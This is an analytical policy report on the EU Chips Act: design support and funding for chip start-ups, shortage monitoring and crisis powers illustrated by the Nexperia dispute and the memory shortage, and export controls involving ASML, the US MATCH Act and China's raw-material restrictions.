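Design accounts for more than half of the value added in the chip industry, according to an estimate cited by the European Commission. Fabless companies, which design chips but outsource their manufacture, grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2011 and 2021, while companies that design and manufacture their own chips grew by 63%. EU companies earn only about 1% of the world's fabless revenue.

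That figure understates Europe's strength in chip design. Europe accounted for 14.7% of new chip designs in 2018, and the market researcher IBS expects its share to be 11.8% in 2030. Most of this work is done inside companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics, whose sales do not count as fabless revenue. Their engineers know cars and industrial machines well, but they mostly design for mature nodes, where margins are lower, and have had little reason to learn the methods used for AI processors.

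A new chip design company has to pay for years of work before it sells anything. It licenses design software and ready-made circuit blocks, hires scarce engineers and buys test wafers from a foundry. A mistake can require new masks and cause months of delay. These costs rise steeply at advanced nodes. The company must also find customers during this time, which is hard where few local buyers need such chips.

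European investors are better at funding new chip companies than at helping them grow. In 2023, European deep-tech start-ups, a group that includes chip companies, raised about a fifth as much capital as American ones, according to a European Investment Bank report cited by the European Commission. They raised more than half as much at the earliest stages, but only about a tenth as much in the later rounds that pay for growth. Many founders therefore take American or Asian money, move their headquarters or sell the company, and Europe loses much of the later profit from the early research it paid for.

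### A late design platform

The design platform is meant to lower the first of these costs. It will let small companies use design software, circuit blocks and the pilot lines' design kits through a shared cloud system. Nine support teams will help users turn an idea into a design that a foundry can make. The Chips Joint Undertaking will provide about €220 million for grants and training for start-ups, and participating states are to match that amount. The EU planned to spend €400 million on the platform in all, less than a quarter of what it is spending on the pilot lines.

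The Commission first expected the platform to begin operating by the end of 2025. At that point it had chosen twelve research organisations to run the platform but was still looking for a supplier for the central cloud system. The Commission then planned to admit the first users in the second half of 2026, and by early December there was no clear public sign that it had done so. The project needs seven linked calls for proposals, and software vendors, owners of circuit designs and cloud companies all have to take part. The pilot lines could start sooner because research institutes already had buildings, staff and partners.

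Universities have an alternative in EUROPRACTICE, which the EU has supported since 1995 and which gives more than 600 of them low-cost access to design software and foundries. The Commission intends to merge it into the new platform within two years of the launch. The European Court of Auditors found that some measures of its content and use were below target, which suggests that providing access does not guarantee use. The new platform leaves Europe dependent on American design software for advanced chips, although its central cloud will also offer open-source tools.

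The competence centres advise small companies and direct them to the pilot lines and the platform. They now exist in every member state and in Norway. The EU pays up to €1 million a year per country for four years, and each government matches this. The centres opened in 2025 and are not yet well known. By the end of that year they had started no training programmes, although the shortage of engineers was one of the reasons for creating them. The Act also provided for a "design centre of excellence" label, but the Commission never introduced it because it would have brought neither money nor legal advantages.

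### The Chips Fund

The Chips Fund supports companies in two ways. The European Innovation Council, the EU's agency for high-risk start-ups, selected 24 companies for €300 million in funding, made up of €62 million in grants and €238 million in recommended equity investment. The European Investment Fund invests through private venture capital funds, which had put €116 million into 31 companies by late 2025.

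The European Commission calls the fund "highly effective", mainly because the Innovation Council allocated its whole budget in two years. This shows that companies want the money, but not that the investments are good. The Commission hoped the €300 million would attract €900 million from private investors, but its evaluation doesn't state how much private money has arrived.

The sums are also small for later funding rounds, where Europe is weakest. The Innovation Council provides an average of €12.5 million per company, and the venture funds provide less than €4 million. A separate EU programme for growing companies has selected eight chip and quantum firms for a total of €180 million, an average of €22.5 million each. Such amounts can pay for a prototype, and perhaps for production of a simple chip, but developing a data-centre processor costs far more. The Commission concludes that the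 fund was too small and that companies designing leading-edge chips will need larger and steadier support.

### Three European designers

Axelera AI, based in Eindhoven, designs chips that run trained AI models in cameras, robots and industrial machines. TSMC makes Axelera's first product, Metis, at 12 nm. The company raised $68 million in 2024, and in March 2025 the EU's supercomputing partnership awarded it up to €61.6 million to develop Titania, a chip for data centres. Metis is the kind of AI chip that ESMC's Dresden plant could make once it opens.

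The French company VSORA has chosen a harder market, where it would compete directly with Nvidia. Its Jotunn8 processor, designed for TSMC's 5 nm process, is meant to run large AI models in data centres. VSORA raised $46 million for it in April 2025, while Nvidia spent almost $13 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year. Most AI developers also already know Nvidia's software. A small rival can still succeed if its chip runs certain models much more cheaply, but it has to persuade data-centre operators to adapt their software.

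SiPearl, also French, designed its Rhea1 chip for JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany. Rhea1 is a general-purpose server processor with high-bandwidth memory, designed for TSMC's 6 nm process. In July 2025 SiPearl completed a €130 million funding round, with money from the French state and the European Innovation Council's investment fund. The chip was years late, and JUPITER does its AI work on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. Even so, the public order gave SiPearl its first customer before it had a finished chip, an advantage that most European chip start-ups lack. The Commission now wants to use public purchasing more widely under Chips Act 2.0.

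## Shortage monitoring and crisis powers

New factories and pilot lines take years to add to Europe's chip supply, so the Chips Act also created a system to deal with shortages in the meantime. Officials monitor the supply chain, and in a serious shortage the EU can declare a crisis, which gives the Commission special powers. The first real test came in October 2025, when China stopped exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of car chips. The EU did not declare a crisis, and exports resumed only after a truce between the United States and China.

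### From monitoring to a declared crisis

The Commission monitors the supply chain with the European Semiconductor Board, a committee of senior national officials that the Commission chairs. They map which products Europe buys from only a few suppliers and follow indicators that might give early warning of a shortage. The Commission's system, SCAN, uses customs data to track these dependencies for the EU and for each member state. Customs data do not show how many chips a car maker has in stock or which other part could replace a missing one.

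Companies can report problems through an alert system that the European Commission opened in 2023. The Commission admits that companies have made little use of it and rely on their own business contacts for early warnings. Participants in its workshops thought the monitoring focused too much on chip makers and should also cover distributors and large buyers. Several governments have not given the Commission complete lists of the key companies in their countries.

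If the signs are serious, the Commission calls an extraordinary meeting of the Board. National officials discuss how severe the shortage is, whether to buy chips jointly and whether the EU should declare a crisis. The Commission also consults governments outside the EU that might help.

Only the Council can declare a crisis, on a proposal from the Commission, and only if a chip shortage endangers the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in a critical sector. The Act's critical sectors are energy, transport, banking and finance, health, water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, food, defence and security. Car making is not on the list, although the shortage that led to the Act hit car makers hardest. A lack of chips for trains or ambulances might qualify under transport or health, but a shortage that only halted car production probably would not.

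The European Commission estimates that monitoring costs companies about €0.6 million a year, the EU about €1.5 million, and national authorities together about €1.5 million. The shortage of 2021 and 2022 cost car makers so much more that monitoring would pay for itself even if it only slightly reduced the damage from the next one. But €3.6 million a year does not buy much analysis, and the Commission says it lacks the specialist staff to follow the market continuously.

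### Three powers, one of them ready

A declared crisis would give the Commission three powers. The table shows how far it had prepared each of them by late 2025.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Require companies to report their production capacity and current disruptions | Ready |
| Priority-rated orders | Require certain plants to fill an order for a critical sector first | Unusable: no plants until 2028 and no detailed rules |
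| Common purchasing | Buy chips for member states if at least two ask for it | Legally possible, but the Commission had not finished its procedures |

Priority-rated orders apply to plants with one of the Act's two official statuses. Four projects received a status in October 2025: those of ESMC and Infineon in Dresden, STMicroelectronics in Catania and ams Osram in Premstätten. The European Commission says plants subject to such orders will not be operating until 2028. The Commission also had not adopted the detailed rules for these orders when it finished its evaluation, published in June 2026.

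Even after 2028 this power will be narrow. A priority order moves one customer ahead of another without adding to the supply of chips, so it helps only when a European plant already makes the needed product. None of the four projects will make memory or AI processors.

Common purchasing covers public procurement, so it could help a government that needs chips for its army or hospitals, but not a car maker. Governments also mostly buy finished equipment, so they would probably rarely need to buy chips separately.

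### Nexperia

Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap transistors and simple logic chips that are essential to cars and industrial machines. It made wafers in Europe and sent them to China for packaging and testing, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, a manager there told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

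The dispute began with American export controls. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia. Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German regulators scrutinize Nexperia transactions amid US export pressures* (2025) reports that US officials had already told the Dutch government in June that they wanted Nexperia to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and show that it was more independent of Wingtech. Zhang refused to resign.

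On 30 September the Dutch economics minister applied the Goods Availability Act to Nexperia, the first time the law had been used on a technology company. The order barred Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries, branches and offices from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports that the government feared Wingtech would move European production to China.

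Nexperia's European managers had meanwhile complained of mismanagement to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The court took its first measures on 1 October. By 7 October it had suspended Zhang and put an independent administrator in charge of almost all of Wingtech's voting rights. Nexperia stressed that the court ruling and the government order were separate. This mattered later because the minister could suspend the order but had no power over the ruling.

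China responded with export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. This left chips made from European wafers stuck in China after packaging. Companies in Europe, the United States and Japan reported delays, and by the end of October there were fears of production stoppages, especially at European car makers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025).

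The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned in *When the chips are down* that the Dutch intervention could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. This proved right in the short term, since China imposed its controls in response to the Dutch measures. The longer term is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much production Wingtech would have moved if the minister had done nothing.

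The shortage also exposed a weakness in the Act's focus on factories. Europe already had the fab that made the chips, but they were packaged in China, so another fab would not have helped. Of the first eleven factories approved for aid under the Act, only two, in Novara and Erfurt, are for packaging.

### How the block ended

Relief came from a one-year trade-war truce between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, under which the United States postponed its rule on subsidiaries. On 1 November China announced that it would ease the controls on Nexperia, as Lawfare recounts. Dutch officials then held talks with the Chinese authorities, and on 19 November the minister suspended the order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes China's steps to restore the supply of chips as "a show of goodwill". The crisis powers in the Chips Act played no part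 in this.

Nexperia itself has not recovered so easily. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into the company and kept Wingtech from regaining control of it, according to Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026). By then Nexperia had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, including important packaging operations. It recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half of that year's revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

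Each side is now replacing what it lost. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and paying other manufacturers to help. The Chinese business began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has restarted the Dongguan plant. Nexperia's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was 9.3% more than in the previous quarter, but still about 25% below the 2024 quarterly average.

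Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other. Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia seeks $2 billion from Wingtech and three others (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber allowed the officials it had appointed at Nexperia to look for new investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

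Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, told Reuters that month that the two businesses could still reunite. He also said the Dutch business had gained from customers who want a supply chain independent of China. The dispute has therefore produced some of the diversification European officials hoped for, but it has done the company great harm.

### Why nobody declared a crisis

The European Commission says that some disruptions since 2023 did not meet the legal test, for instance because they affected sectors outside the Act's list. In the Nexperia case, it instead emphasises the difficulty of finding out quickly whether any critical sector was in danger.

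To judge whether the missing transistors threatened the supply of hospital ventilators, an official would need to know which manufacturers used Nexperia's parts, how many weeks of stock they had and whether a rival's part would fit. Only the companies know this, and the Commission can force them to disclose information only after the Council has declared a crisis. Until then, the Commission relies on companies to volunteer the evidence for declaring one.

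The Commission responded by creating a Task Force on Situational Analysis within the Board. Eight member states volunteered experts, although a footnote elsewhere in the evaluation gives the number as six. The experts collect and analyse evidence when a situation is changing too fast for officials to coordinate all 27 countries, and they report to the full Board. A smaller group made sense because the Board normally meets only four times a year, but the task force has no more power to demand information than the Board does.

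Declaring a crisis would probably have achieved little. Information requests could have shown which companies were close to running out of chips, but no plant was yet subject to priority orders, and joint purchasing could not have freed chips that China refused to release. A declaration might also have led worried companies to order more than they needed. The EU was therefore probably right not to declare a crisis, but it decided without knowing how serious the shortage was.

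### The memory shortage

China created the Nexperia shortage with export controls and could end it by lifting them. The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 is harder to remedy because it comes from demand. Besides high-bandwidth memory, AI data centres need large amounts of ordinary working memory (DRAM) and flash memory (NAND), which keeps data when the power is off.

The market researcher IBS estimated in February 2026 that manufacturers can meet only part of this demand: 56 to 66% for high-bandwidth memory, 58 to 72% for separately sold DRAM chips and 75 to 85% for flash memory. The European Commission cites these estimates.

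Memory makers serve AI data centres first, because high-bandwidth memory and server-grade DRAM earn them higher margins. This leaves less ordinary DRAM for other buyers, and its price has risen steeply. Most flash memory plants were already running near full capacity, so higher prices must account for a large part of the growth in memory sales.

Manufacturers cannot respond quickly to a shortage. New plants take years to build, and customers then have to test and approve the chips. Processing more wafers in existing plants does little to increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because the equipment for stacking and packaging the chips is also scarce. Even data-centre operators, who are supplied first, may have to delay projects.

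The memory shortage fits the Act better than Nexperia did in one respect, because digital infrastructure is on the list of critical sectors. But the crisis powers would be of little use. Europe has no memory plant that could receive a priority order, and none of the projects approved so far will provide one. If the Commission bought memory for several governments, it would compete with the largest cloud companies for the same limited supply. Any chips it obtained would leave fewer for other buyers, including some European manufacturers.

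Diplomacy would also help less here, because neither South Korea nor Japan is holding chips back. Both are friendly to the EU, and together they had 62% of the world's memory manufacturing capacity in 2023. The EU could ask their governments to encourage companies to reserve some supply for hospitals or telecom networks. European buyers can also sign longer contracts or redesign products to use less memory, neither of which requires a declared crisis.

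### The exercise of November 2025

On 24 November 2025, five days after the Dutch minister suspended the Nexperia order, the Commission held a crisis exercise in Brussels. Officials from all 27 member states took part, some from the Board and others from the Council's working party on industry. ChipDiplo, a consortium that the EU helps to fund, wrote the scenario, in which disruption at the world's chip manufacturing centres caused a shortage in Europe.

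The Commission's research service briefed each country on its own situation. The participants worked out how the shortage would affect critical sectors and discussed how to limit the damage, including with the Act's crisis powers. They concluded that officials need a mandate to collect precise and reliable data on disruptions, even to prevent a crisis. Officials had just faced the same problem in the Nexperia dispute.

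The European Commission also takes the exercise as a sign that the Board is ready, because its members responded "proactively and cooperatively". This is weak evidence, because governments find it easier to cooperate when no real factory in their country is about to close. The exercise simulated the period leading up to a crisis, and the Commission admits it has not yet tested how its own departments would handle company data during one.

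An earlier project better supports the finding about data. The Commission and national governments tried to assess how a conflict in the Indo-Pacific would affect Europe's supply of advanced chips. They asked companies about their suppliers, customers and stocks through surveys, workshops and interviews. Companies did not have to answer, and the Commission found the information too limited to identify critical dependencies and bottlenecks in enough detail. It did confirm, as expected, that a severe shortage would seriously affect the car, space, defence and telecom industries.

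### Industry's objections

Companies worry that information about their supply chains could reach competitors. A rival could use a list of suppliers and stock levels to find where a company is vulnerable, and a supplier could use it to work out how much it could charge. Companies also have to avoid breaking competition law when they share such data. Some complain that different parts of the Commission and national governments ask for the same information without coordinating. National authorities told the Commission that companies often did not take part because they did not know what the data was for.

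The Commission accepts that confidentiality concerns are legitimate and that its safeguards are not yet good enough. It mainly replies that preparing in advance would be cheaper and safer than collecting data in a hurry during a crisis. It also argues that the United States can compel companies to disclose data for national security, but the American law it cites deals with unfair foreign trade practices.

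The Commission has kept most of the monitoring results from industry, partly to protect confidential data and partly for fear that news of a shortage would set off panic buying. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that supplies data and learns nothing in return has little reason to supply it again. Publishing combined figures for whole product groups would give companies useful information without revealing any one company's stocks. Under Chips Act 2.0, the Commission could request combined data before a crisis.

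Industry representatives also fear that the crisis powers would bring a heavy administrative burden. The European Commission replies that it would use them only in critical situations, and only where necessary and proportionate. Priority orders would probably do more harm by delaying other orders than by adding paperwork. A plant running near full capacity can only fill one order early by delaying another, so an urgent order of chips for medical equipment might leave a car maker without any. Companies that received state aid for their plants have little ground for complaint, since they agreed to take priority orders in return.

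Workshop participants said that the practical steps for using the powers were unclear. The Commission answered that the steps depend on the crisis, and that in some cases priority orders or common purchasing might not work. This is a fair reason for not deciding in advance which power to use, but it does not explain why companies still had no detailed rules on how a priority order would work more than two years after the Act took effect.

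## Export controls and their conflict with subsidies

An export control forbids companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or makes them apply for a licence first. American export controls started the Nexperia dispute, and Chinese ones then caused a chip shortage. Car makers could get chips again after both governments suspended some of their rules. The Chips Act contains no export controls, but they affect Europe because it is home to ASML, whose lithography machines every maker of advanced AI chips needs, and because it buys almost all its AI chips from American companies, whose exports the US government controls.

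Controls can also undo some of what subsidies pay for. Most of the €15.3 billion in aid the Commission has approved under the Act supports mature chips and their suppliers. If Chinese companies cannot buy machines to make advanced chips, they may build more factories for mature ones and compete with the plants European taxpayers are helping to fund.

### From EUV to older machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The first Trump administration objected, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML shipped the machine. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The legal side was simple because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which civilian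 goods with military uses need an export licence. The EU copies that list into its own law.

Machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light are harder to control. The best of them use immersion lithography, which holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. A Chinese fab can use the same immersion machine to make car chips or processors at about 7 nm. Any rule that blocks the machine's use for AI chips therefore also affects the production of ordinary chips.

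In October 2022 the United States restricted what its own toolmakers could sell to advanced Chinese fabs, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. From September 2023 the Dutch government required export licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. A month later the United States used its own law to restrict shipments of two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to certain Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to these two models, partly to regain control over decisions about a Dutch company. ASML now applies to The Hague for these licences instead of Washington.

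### Why The Hague decides

The Dutch foreign ministry decides whether ASML gets an export licence. It can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it, and at the end of 2023 it partly revoked one for shipments to China. A 2021 EU regulation sets a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities apply the list and grant the licences. Export controls involve both trade, which is an EU power, and national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states.

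*New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the American think tank CSIS, states that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control goods that the Wassenaar list leaves out. This is too strong for the Netherlands, because the EU regulation lets a member state add goods to its own list for reasons of public security, and the Dutch used this provision for DUV machines. But CSIS is right that such steps take time and need domestic political support, and that the EU has no enforcement agency like the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

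The Commission has slowly gained influence over the common list. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so new entries have become hard to agree on. In 2025 the Commission added some chip-making equipment to the EU list without waiting for Wassenaar. But it still has no say over individual licences, so even if it plans Europe's chip supply for a decade, it cannot control exports of the one product that other governments cannot buy elsewhere.

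National control let the Netherlands act quickly, since it did not need 26 other governments to agree. It also leaves a country of 18 million people to face the United States and China when they object to its decisions. China directed its anger over Nexperia at a Dutch company, and CSIS expects new American controls on ASML to expose the Netherlands to the same treatment.

### How American law reaches Dutch machines

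American export rules still apply to goods and technology after they leave the country. One rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. For most goods, it applies only if the controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, usually 25%, but Washington can lower the threshold to zero. A second, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts. Since October 2022, a third rule has required US citizens and residents, wherever they work, to get permission to help advanced Chinese fabs.

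ASML is exposed to all of them. It owns a company in San Diego, bought in 2013, that makes light sources for its machines, and it employs many Americans. The machines also contain chips designed with American software. The United States could therefore stop most of ASML's sales to China without asking the Dutch government. The United States has so far used this power sparingly, and it exempted the Netherlands and Japan when it widened the foreign direct product rule for chip-making equipment in December 2024.

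### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would largely remove that discretion. Two senators from each party introduced it in April. The House already had a version, which its Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

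The MATCH Act's supporters want to close a gap between American and allied export rules. American toolmakers cannot sell certain machines to certain Chinese fabs, while Dutch and Japanese competitors can still sell comparable ones. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, makes this case. The original bill would ban DUV exports to all of China, name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

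The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), leaves more of the detail to officials and allows more time:

| Time after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin talks with allied governments |
| 90 days | Identify the chokepoint machines and the Chinese fabs that matter most |
| 120 days | Report to Congress on the talks |
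| 240 days | Certify that allies have matched US controls, or extend US controls to their goods |
| Up to 300 days | The same, if officials grant the single extension allowed |

If the president signed this version at the end of 2026, the main deadline would fall in late August 2027. By then, the Netherlands would need rules to refuse licences for the listed fabs by default and to require licences for servicing machines already there. If it did not comply, the United States could act against machines with any American content.

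The bill would let officials lift the American controls once an ally has adopted its own, but they would have to restore them within 60 days if they found that the ally had weakened its rules "through licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch foreign ministry would still grant or refuse each licence, but American officials would judge whether it refused enough of them. The American controls would expire after five years.

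Restricting servicing may matter more than restricting new sales. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and regular adjustment, so a fab that loses ASML's engineers will eventually produce less, even if it has stockpiled machines. This makes the bill stronger than a sales ban, but also more provocative, because Chinese companies bought many of these machines legally and in good faith.

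Opposition has grown as a decision in Congress approaches. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe. Even if there are no illegal exports, that does not answer the bill's supporters, who object to sales that Dutch law allows.

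The Dutch parliament told American lawmakers in a letter that the MATCH Act could weaken the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). The bill was not yet law. Its backers planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

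### Europe as a buyer of AI chips

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted all countries into three groups of AI chip buyers. The first group could import freely and included ten EU countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU countries, including Poland, Austria, Czechia and Portugal, were in the second group, which faced a limit on imports. China and other countries under American arms embargoes made up the third.

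Each country in the second group was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data centres that passed an American security review. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large data centres with public support, are each meant to hold around 100,000 advanced processors. Poland could not have filled one without American approval. A German company would also have had to check American law before moving processors to its own site in Czechia, although the EU is supposed to be a single market.

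The Commission objected on the day the rule appeared, arguing that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. American chip makers and cloud companies had lobbied hard against it, so Europe's objections were probably not decisive. In August 2025, the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its security requirements with American ones.

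The rules now in force target China and countries through which chips might reach it. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). No EU country is on that list. The rule also treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large numbers of them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Data-centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the access.

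European data centres have to comply as well. An operator in Frankfurt that rents out Nvidia processors must find out whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns its customer. Because the chips are American, American law regulates a service that a European company provides in Europe.

| Goods or service | Position in early December 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Licence needed; none has reached China | Netherlands |
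| Immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:1970i on | Licence needed | Netherlands |
| AI chips for EU countries | No national limits | United States |
| AI chips for China | Licence needed | United States |
| Large-scale remote use by Chinese companies | Licence needed since 19 November | United States |

For a European buyer, the speed of change may be a bigger problem than the present rules. The November rule took effect on the 19th, three days after its announcement and without public consultation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A data centre takes years to plan and build, but in less than two years the United States has capped chip exports to most EU countries, lifted the cap and begun to regulate their customers.

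### China's counter-controls

China's strongest position is in raw materials. It has answered American and allied controls with licence requirements of its own, some aimed at the United States and some at every buyer.

| Start | Chinese measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, for all countries | Exports fell to almost nothing that month, then partly recovered |
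| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended from November 2025; suspension extended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them, for all countries | The November 2025 truce left this system in place |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese material | Suspended in November 2025 for one year |

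Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension by only two months, to January, whereas the first suspension lasted a year. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on sales to American military users remains. Neither suspension removes the licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025 for European buyers. The short extension suggests that Beijing wants to keep the truce but be able to end it soon.

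China's rules of October 2025 copied the American method. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and China would have reviewed case by case any use in making chips at 14 nm or below. ASML's machines use strong rare-earth magnets to position the wafer, so China could have claimed authority over Dutch machines on much the same grounds as the United States.

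Europe depends heavily on China for these materials. China refines well over 90% of the world's gallium, and it supplies about 98% of the EU's rare-earth magnets and practically all of its heavy rare earths. This dependence directly affects the Chips Act, since Infineon's subsidised plant in Villach makes its power chips from gallium nitride. The European Court of Auditors named raw materials and export controls among the outside factors that the Act's success depends on, but none of the 21 approved projects will produce gallium.

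Gallium is one of the cheaper dependencies to reduce. The world produces less than about 1,000 tonnes of it a year, and the chip industry uses small amounts per wafer. Europe could store several years' supply for a small fraction of the cost of one factory. It could also resume extracting gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, which it did until low Chinese prices drove its producers out of the market. Dependence on rare-earth magnets is harder to reduce, because car makers and wind-turbine builders need them in much larger quantities.

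### What lost sales cost ASML

ASML and the Dutch government argue that export controls leave toolmakers with less money for research. ASML's annual reports show that its sales in China rose sharply after the first wave of controls. In the table, the 2025 figures use ASML's total revenue of €32.7 billion and China's share as given by CSIS. The 2026 share comes from ifeng.com (凤凰网).

| Year | Sales in China (€ billion) | Share of ASML's revenue |
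|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 2025 | About 8.8 | 27% |
| 2026 | Not yet reported | About 20% |

Some press reports put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at nearly a third, probably because they exclude servicing. Either way, the controls of 2022 and 2023 did not cost ASML money in the short run. Chinese fabs bought what they could before the rules tightened, and ASML had machines to sell them because customers elsewhere were delaying orders. ASML's research spending rose from €3.3 billion in 2022 to about €4.7 billion in 2025.

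Between 2024 and 2025, ASML's revenue from China fell by about €1.4 billion, but its total revenue rose by about €4.4 billion because of demand for AI chips. Customers elsewhere will also make some of the chips that Chinese fabs cannot, and they will need ASML's machines to do it.

The MATCH Act would be a larger shock. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion (about €8 billion) of sales are at risk. At ASML's gross margin of roughly 53%, losing that much would reduce gross profit by a little over €4 billion a year, almost as much as the company spends on research. But ASML made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025 and in January 2026 announced plans to buy back up to €12 billion of shares by 2028. It could afford to protect its research budget, although shareholders would receive less.

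Smaller suppliers are less able to absorb lost sales. Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, has warned that the American measures would burden European companies disproportionately. Zeiss also receives aid under the Chips Act, so an American law could reduce orders for a company that German taxpayers are paying to expand. The €8 billion that ASML could lose in a year is more than half of all the aid approved under the Act since 2023. A European government that wants a strong equipment industry therefore has more to gain from a tolerable agreement on controls than from another round of grants.

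ASML also argues that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. In December 2025, China introduced a rule requiring its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but CSIS estimates that domestic lithography meets only about 1% of the country's needs. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers a protected market, but the government is already creating one despite continued foreign sales. Still, those sales probably slow the weakest Chinese suppliers, because a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to use a worse machine.

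### Did controls cause China's mature-chip expansion?

The timing of equipment sales in SEMI's figures only partly supports the explanation that export controls caused the steep rise in China's share of the world's chip investment since 2012. According to this explanation, Beijing wants to spend money on chips, and the money goes into mature nodes because foreign governments block the advanced machines.

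| Year | Equipment sales in China ($ billion) | World ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.5 | 36.9 | 6.8% |
| 2018 | 13.1 | 64.5 | 20% |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 107.6 | 26% |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 117.1 | 42.3% |

China gained about 13 percentage points by 2018, before the United States restricted Huawei or the Dutch blocked the export of the EUV machine. State funds and a growing electronics industry explain that gain. China gained another 6 points by 2022 and 16 more in the two years after the broad American controls. Only these last 22 points, about 60% of the total, could be a response to controls.

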